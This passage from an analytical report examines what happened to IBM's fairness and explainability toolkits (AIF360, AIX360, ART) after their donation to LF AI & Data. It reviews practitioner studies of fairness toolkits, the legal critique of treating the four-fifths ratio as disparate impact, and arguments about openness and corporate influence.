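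### What became of the Trusted AI Committee

The committee that had recruited the toolkits finished its statement of principles in late 2020. The principles, abbreviated as (R)REPEATS, are reproducibility, robustness, equitability, privacy, explainability, accountability, transparency and security.

The planned badge for projects, which LF AI & Data had announced in October 2019, made less progress. In May 2023 the members were still discussing "whether we want to go ahead with badges", according to the notes in *GAC Responsible AI Workstream*. *Trusted AI*, which LF AI & Data updated after the committee was wound up in 2024, still lists the badge as a "future direction". The badge was probably never issued. ART's OpenSSF badge is unrelated, since it covers how a project develops its software.

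By October 2022 the committee had lost its leadership. Susan Malaika of IBM called a meeting for October 31 to decide whether to keep meeting monthly, who would host, and who would find speakers. Seven of the twelve people invited worked for IBM. The notes do not record who had left, but Singh, IBM's original co-chair, is not among the four chairs on a later list. Malaika is the only one of the four from IBM. The others were affiliated with Hewlett Packard Enterprise, the ONNX project, and several organizations including Microsoft and HEC Montréal.

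The new chairs revived the committee and shifted its focus. From early 2023, members talked mostly about generative AI and the European Union's AI Act. Their plans that September included a podcast, a standard format for disclosing an AI system's contents, and a study of how to evaluate language models. They also reported that the presentation had been hard to create because the committee's Slack messages disappeared after three months.

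The last meeting in the committee's public notes took place on 28 September 2023, but the group moved its scheduling and recordings to another system that month and may well have gone on meeting. In February 2024 the foundation folded the committee into its Generative AI Commons as the Responsible AI Workstream, which left the toolkits without a committee of their own. LF AI & Data explained that trusted AI should run through all of the Commons' work, and promised a "deliverable-based approach". AIF360 and most of AIX360 were made for models that sort people or predict outcomes, and they were now a side issue in a group devoted to generative AI.

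### IBM's next donation

In April 2025, IBM made a similar donation of three projects, which the Linux Foundation announced in *AI Workflows Get New Open Source Tools to Advance Document Intelligence*. Docling turns documents into data that AI systems can use, Data Prep Kit cleans and prepares data for language models, and BeeAI is for building and running AI agents. None of the three is mainly a tool for fairness, robustness or explanation.

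IBM had built Data Prep Kit to train its own Granite language models, and it hoped to benefit from outside developers' improvements, as FOSS Force reported. The choice of projects suggests that IBM, like most technology companies, had shifted its effort towards generative AI. This is uncertain because neither IBM nor the foundation has published how many people IBM assigns to each project.

By March 2026 the Linux Foundation counted 2,620 contributors to Docling, from 373 organisations. That was nearly seven times its count for AIF360, which had been public for more than seven years. The platform's data should be treated with caution here too, since it wrongly describes Docling as a project for documenting endangered languages. BeeAI had 253 contributors from 32 organisations. Data Prep Kit, donated to the same foundation together with Docling, had 138 contributors, one fewer than AIX360,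 from seven organisations.

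## What user studies and critiques say about company-built toolkits

Between 2021 and 2023, four groups of researchers asked machine-learning practitioners about fairness toolkits or watched them work. Studies like these can show whether people use a toolkit sensibly, which download counts and release dates can't. We can learn something about AIF360 from the results, but little about ART or AIX360.

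### Practitioners at work

In *Towards Fairness in Practice*, Richardson, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2021) had 20 practitioners use fairness toolkits to make critical decisions in a simulated scenario. Surveys and interviews showed that the toolkits strongly influenced the practitioners' decisions, but that the design and presentation of the results needed much improvement.

Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh compared six open-source toolkits, including AIF360, and studied practitioners' needs through interviews and a survey. *Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits* (Lee, 2021) presented the work as a test of whether the tools were fit for commercial use. According to Thirunahari's slides on the paper, the gaps included poor compatibility and integration with other tools, too little support for complex algorithms, and inadequate documentation. These are the faults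 that a change of host is most likely to fix, because outside contributors can write connectors and documentation. For AIF360, that depended on attracting contributors, and development slowed after the donation.

Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, tested AIF360 and Fairlearn, a toolkit that began at Microsoft. They asked 11 practitioners to think aloud while using the tools, then surveyed another 56 people to see how general the findings were. Participants copied example code, and some reshaped their problem to fit the toolkit.

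Reshaping could hide a disparity. Suppose a lender wants to know whether it charges women higher interest than men. The disparate impact ratio requires a yes-or-no outcome, so an analyst might count any rate below 8% as favourable. If every woman pays 7.9% and every man 4%, the ratio is 1, which indicates perfect parity.

Lee and Singh were also among Deng's co-authors, so the two studies are not fully independent.

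The most recent of the four studies also used AIF360. Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, interviewed 30 practitioners, of whom nine already knew AIF360 and 11 knew Fairlearn. The other ten had no practical experience of fairness methods. Everyone planned a model to predict which hospital patients would be readmitted within 30 days. The ten newcomers then had a tutorial on one of the toolkits, five on each, and a second task, predicting who would make heavy use of medical services. (In describing AIF360 and Fairlearn as the most studied toolkits, Balayn and colleagues cite Deng's paper and Lee and Singh's but not Richardson's, whose participants had therefore probably used other tools.)

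Before the tutorial, the newcomers did not naturally think about fairness. Afterwards they discussed unfair predictions, compared metrics and looked for remedies. But 12 of the 30 participants used the toolkit uncritically. They ran every metric without considering what it meant, or accepted a model once a figure, often an arbitrary one, looked right. One participant said, "Fairness for many companies is just a small checkbox." The 12 were six of the ten newcomers, four of the nine participants with some experience, and two of the 11 with the most.

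The toolkits may have contributed less to the newcomers' improvement than it seems. The newcomers' sessions, about two hours in total, also included questions about harm, and one newcomer credited the discussion more than the software. Participants were unpaid volunteers, some recruited from the toolkits' own chat channels, so they were probably more interested in fairness than most developers. If so, the checkbox habit could be more common in ordinary companies than among the participants.

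Contact with researchers or interdisciplinary teams seems to have mattered more than the choice of toolkit. Balayn and colleagues found no notable difference between AIF360 and Fairlearn users in how they thought about harm, but all ten participants who had closer contact of this kind chose their metrics to suit the case. A foundation could in principle arrange such contact, and LF AI's Trusted AI Committee was a natural place for it.

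Participants described several problems that no toolkit or host could solve. They often said that the people who requested a model, not those who built it, would decide whether to deploy it. One thought it would be a problem for a company to admit publicly that it altered a model's answers to make them fairer, as some of AIF360's algorithms do.

The participants also said they adopted toolkits for their compatibility, ease of learning, documentation, open code and frequent maintenance. Balayn and colleagues don't report neutral ownership as a factor. If these practitioners are typical, AIF360 has probably lost more users through slow maintenance since 2020 than through IBM's ownership.

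RBC Borealis, the research lab of a Canadian bank, called AIF360 the most comprehensive open-source toolkit for responsible AI, but similarly warned that using bias-reduction toolkits well requires some expertise in fairness. This is a problem for developers new to the subject, who are the most likely to want a ready-made toolkit.

None of the four studies followed a real system into use, so they can't show whether anyone outside the studies got a fairer decision. This weakness is common in the field. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) reviewed 37 publications for *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* and found that most evaluations dealt with usability and paid much less attention to whether the tools changed how people developed AI.

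*Fairkit-learn*, by Johnson, Bartola and colleagues, compared the models users picked using three tools: the paper's own prototype, AIF360, and scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library. It reported that the prototype could help users pick models up to 67% fairer and up to 10% more accurate than those picked using scikit-learn. These figures come from the tool's makers and don't measure gains over AIF360.

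### Newer systems

*Fairness Practices in Industry* (2025) suggests that some practitioners have moved away from the kind of measurement AIF360 offers. It describes interviews with 11 people at large technology companies who build recommender systems, which choose products, songs or posts for each user. They relied more on intuitive metrics than academic ones, and preferred correcting for several dimensions of bias at once to using traditional demographic methods. The study did not test AIF360, and 11 people can't represent an industry. Still, AIF360 users must first specify a demographic attribute and a favourable outcome, and a list of recommended songs has no obvious favourable outcome. The other 2025 study of such tools, by Mim and colleagues, examined how their code is maintained rather than how people use them.

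Neither study tested whether tools made for tables of records suit language models, but some of AIF360's methods can be used with them. If a bank asks a language model to approve or refuse applicants, AIF360 can compare approval rates between groups as it would for any other model. Reweighing is harder to apply because it requires training the model on weighted cases, which customers of commercial language models usually can't do.

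If the bank uses the model to write letters to applicants, there is no outcome to count. Somebody would first have to sort the letters into categories such as helpful and unhelpful, and the ratio would then depend on that person's judgement. IBM's guidance limits AIF360 to allocating benefits or assessing risk where the groups are well defined, which excludes this use.

### Arithmetic in place of law

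Even for an ordinary yes-or-no decision, a metric can mislead if its name suggests legal authority. In US law, "disparate impact" is a form of discrimination in which a practice harms a protected group more than others, regardless of intent. AIF360 uses the term for one rate divided by another. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, argue that computer scientists derived the ratio from the law by removing most of what gave the law its meaning.

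The ratio comes from a guideline on employment. Federal agencies generally take it as evidence of adverse impact if an employer selects one racial, ethnic or sex group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Watkins and colleagues trace how this became a general test:

- Evidence that an agency would consider became a definition of disparate impact.
- Selection for a job became any favourable outcome, such as a loan or medical care.
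- A comparison among several groups became a comparison between two.
- The group with the highest rate became the majority group, although a minority can have the highest rate.

A court considers much more than a ratio. The two sides may dispute which groups to compare. For example, women firefighters serving Brooklyn could be compared with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. The court will also want a test of statistical significance, which it weighs more heavily than the four-fifths rule. If the difference holds up, the employer can still argue that the practice is necessary to the business, and the parties may examine whether a less discriminatory practice would work.

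Two examples show why a court would want the significance test. Suppose a lender approves six of ten men and four of ten women. The ratio of the women's approval rate to the men's is 0.67, well under the 0.8 threshold, but a gap at least this large would occur about two times in three even if sex made no difference to approval. Now suppose another lender has 10,000 applicants of each sex and approves 60% of the men and 51% of the women. The ratio is 0.85, which passes, although chance can't plausibly explain the gap.

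Watkins and colleagues point out that the ratio also depends on which outcome the user counts. If a bank approves 96% of men and 90% of women, the ratio of approval rates is a reassuring 0.94, but the bank refuses women two and a half times as often as men.

Most of this criticism applies to AIF360, which Watkins and colleagues discuss by name. Its interactive demonstration showed the four-fifths threshold. A tutorial on medical spending, which is unrelated to employment, used a formula equivalent to a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25. It called this "typically desired" for fair predictions. The complaint about majority groups applies less, since AIF360 lets the user choose the advantaged group and the tutorial's formula gives the same result whichever group comes first.

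The evidence of actual harm is weaker than the legal argument. Watkins and colleagues counted more than 178,000 downloads of AIF360 by February 2022, but that figure doesn't show how many users made a legal mistake. Their best example is a data scientist who found no threshold in Fairlearn, looked in AIF360, found 80% and used it. One case can't show how common the error is, but it fits Deng's finding that people copy what they see in examples. McKenna and Chen worked for Parity, an AI-auditing start-up that stood to gain if companies decided free software was not enough. That is a reason to check the argument, but its account of the law holds up regardless of their motives.

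IBM never claimed to have automated the law. It described AIF360 as a starting point for a wider discussion, and its guidance bases the choice of metric on what the user believes about the world. Under that guidance, a bank that believes credit scores accurately reflect people's ability to repay should compare how the model treats men and women who are equally likely to repay. A bank that believes men and women are equally creditworthy, and that past discrimination has distorted the scores, should compare approval rates. This is good advice, and it rightly leaves the moral choice to the user, but a hurried analyst can still copy the 0.8 threshold from a tutorial without reading the guidance.

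Company ownership does not seem to have caused this problem, since Watkins and colleagues praised Microsoft's toolkit, Fairlearn, for avoiding both the legal name and the threshold. Moving AIF360 to the Linux Foundation could not fix it, and they still found the threshold in the toolkit's materials well over a year later. AIF360 needed a maintainer willing to rename a metric and edit some examples.

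### Ethics as a job for engineers

Better tutorials would still leave the decisions to the people who write the code. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) examined how AI ethics toolkits describe the work of ethics and who is supposed to do it. They found 57 candidates in 2021 and chose a varied set of 27, including 16 from technology companies. The set included AIF360 but not ART or AIX360, although it did include LIME, one of the methods in AIX360.

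Most of the toolkits treated ethics as technical work for individual developers and data scientists. Many called for consulting the people an AI system might affect, but gave little advice on how to find them, what to ask, or what to do if they objected. Wong and colleagues noticed that the toolkits also contained little about power inside companies. A data scientist who finds that a profitable model is unfair may have no authority to stop it, and only one toolkit, Design Ethically, had resources to help employees organise.

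This matches what Balayn's participants said about who decides on deployment. Wong and colleagues read the toolkits' documentation, while Balayn and colleagues interviewed practitioners, so their agreement makes the finding somewhat more credible. Neither study shows that a toolkit with better advice would change a company's decision. Madaio worked at Microsoft Research and had contributed to fairness resources himself, so this criticism comes from inside the field.

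AIF360 is typical of the toolkits that Wong and colleagues reviewed. They list its audience as "Data Scientists", and a refused applicant cannot learn how to complain from a ratio of approval rates. But they credit it as one of the few toolkits whose developers acknowledge the limits of a technical solution. Its documentation states that its metrics "clearly do not capture the full scope of fairness in all situations". Wong and colleagues recommend improving toolkits rather than abandoning them, by adding support for non-technical work, for consulting people without technical backgrounds, and for collective action.

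IBM's invitation to people from social science and policy, which it made when it donated the toolkits, was in the same spirit. It also seems unfair to criticize a library of Python functions for not being a guide to public consultation. The objection is stronger against a company that installs AIF360 and considers its ethical work done.

The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, from the American Civil Liberties Union of Washington and its partners, gives community groups outside the industry questions to ask officials and vendors. Residents could use it to ask a city which groups its software had been tested on, and an auditor could then check the answer with AIF360's metrics.

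This is the critique that a new host might have answered best. No host could give data scientists the power to overrule their employers, but a foundation could have invited tenants' groups or disability organisations to help write AIF360's guidance and given them a formal say in it. However, LF AI gave council votes only to top-tier companies and graduated projects, so the transfer extended influence mainly to other technology companies, which share many of IBM's commercial interests.

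### Openness and corporate power

David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in *Open (For Business)* (2023) that openness itself can be a way for companies to gain influence, and developed the argument in *Nature* in 2024. They accept that open AI can be easier to inspect, reuse and extend, but argue that openness alone leaves power concentrated in the few companies with enough data, computing power and skilled labour to build large systems. They add that companies can benefit from outsiders' work on open software, encourage others to build in ways that suit their products, and use claims about openness to influence regulation.

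Their subject is the AI industry at large, especially large models and the software frameworks for building them, and part of the argument doesn't apply to IBM's toolkits. An auditor can run AIF360 on an ordinary laptop, so control of computing power hardly matters.

The point about standards does apply to IBM's toolkits. The data scientist who took the 80% threshold from AIF360 was treating a toolkit's example as a norm, and IBM did not have to lobby for that. IBM's Michael Hind said a US regulator was learning about explainability from AIX360, and the regulator may also have been treating the toolkit's examples as norms.

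There is much less evidence that the donation forestalled regulation. The European Union later adopted its AI Act, and nothing in the record of the transfer shows IBM offering the toolkits as a substitute for law. The slow upkeep of AIF360 also counts against the theory, since a company relying on a toolkit to set the standard for fairness would have good reason to keep it up to date.

A weaker charge, often called ethics-washing, is that companies use ethical projects to improve their reputation without changing what they do. Wong and colleagues cite earlier work that traces corporate talk of "solving" ethical problems to public relations or self-interest. The neglect of AIF360 would fit this charge, since IBM got most of the good publicity in 2018 and 2020, but it would fit an ordinary shift of staff to generative AI equally well. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing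 whether IBM changed or withdrew any of its own products because of what the toolkits revealed. IBM sold similar checks to customers through OpenScale, but that doesn't show it changed its own products.

Whatever IBM's motives, its toolkits are useful to independent researchers, and their openness gives critics better evidence. Balayn and colleagues could build an experiment around AIF360 and publish unflattering results, and Watkins and colleagues could quote the formula in its tutorial. For two of the proprietary products they examined, Salesforce's Einstein and Fairplay's mortgage monitor, Watkins and colleagues had no download figures, and for Einstein they relied on a demonstration and a customer story. IBM's licences had allowed this kind of scrutiny of its toolkits before the donation.

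The foundation does less to answer this critique. The transfer ended IBM's sole control of the toolkits' names and accounts, which makes it harder for IBM to steer the toolkits towards its own products. But technology companies fund the foundation and hold most of the votes, so the transfer spreads corporate influence among several firms without reducing it much.

A shared library also has practical advantages. If every bank wrote its own fairness code, each could make a different mistake, and outsiders would have trouble comparing the results. With a shared library, one correction can reach every user. Errors can spread the same way, as the 80% threshold did, so the benefit depends on maintainers publishing corrections promptly, and AIF360's releases have become rare.
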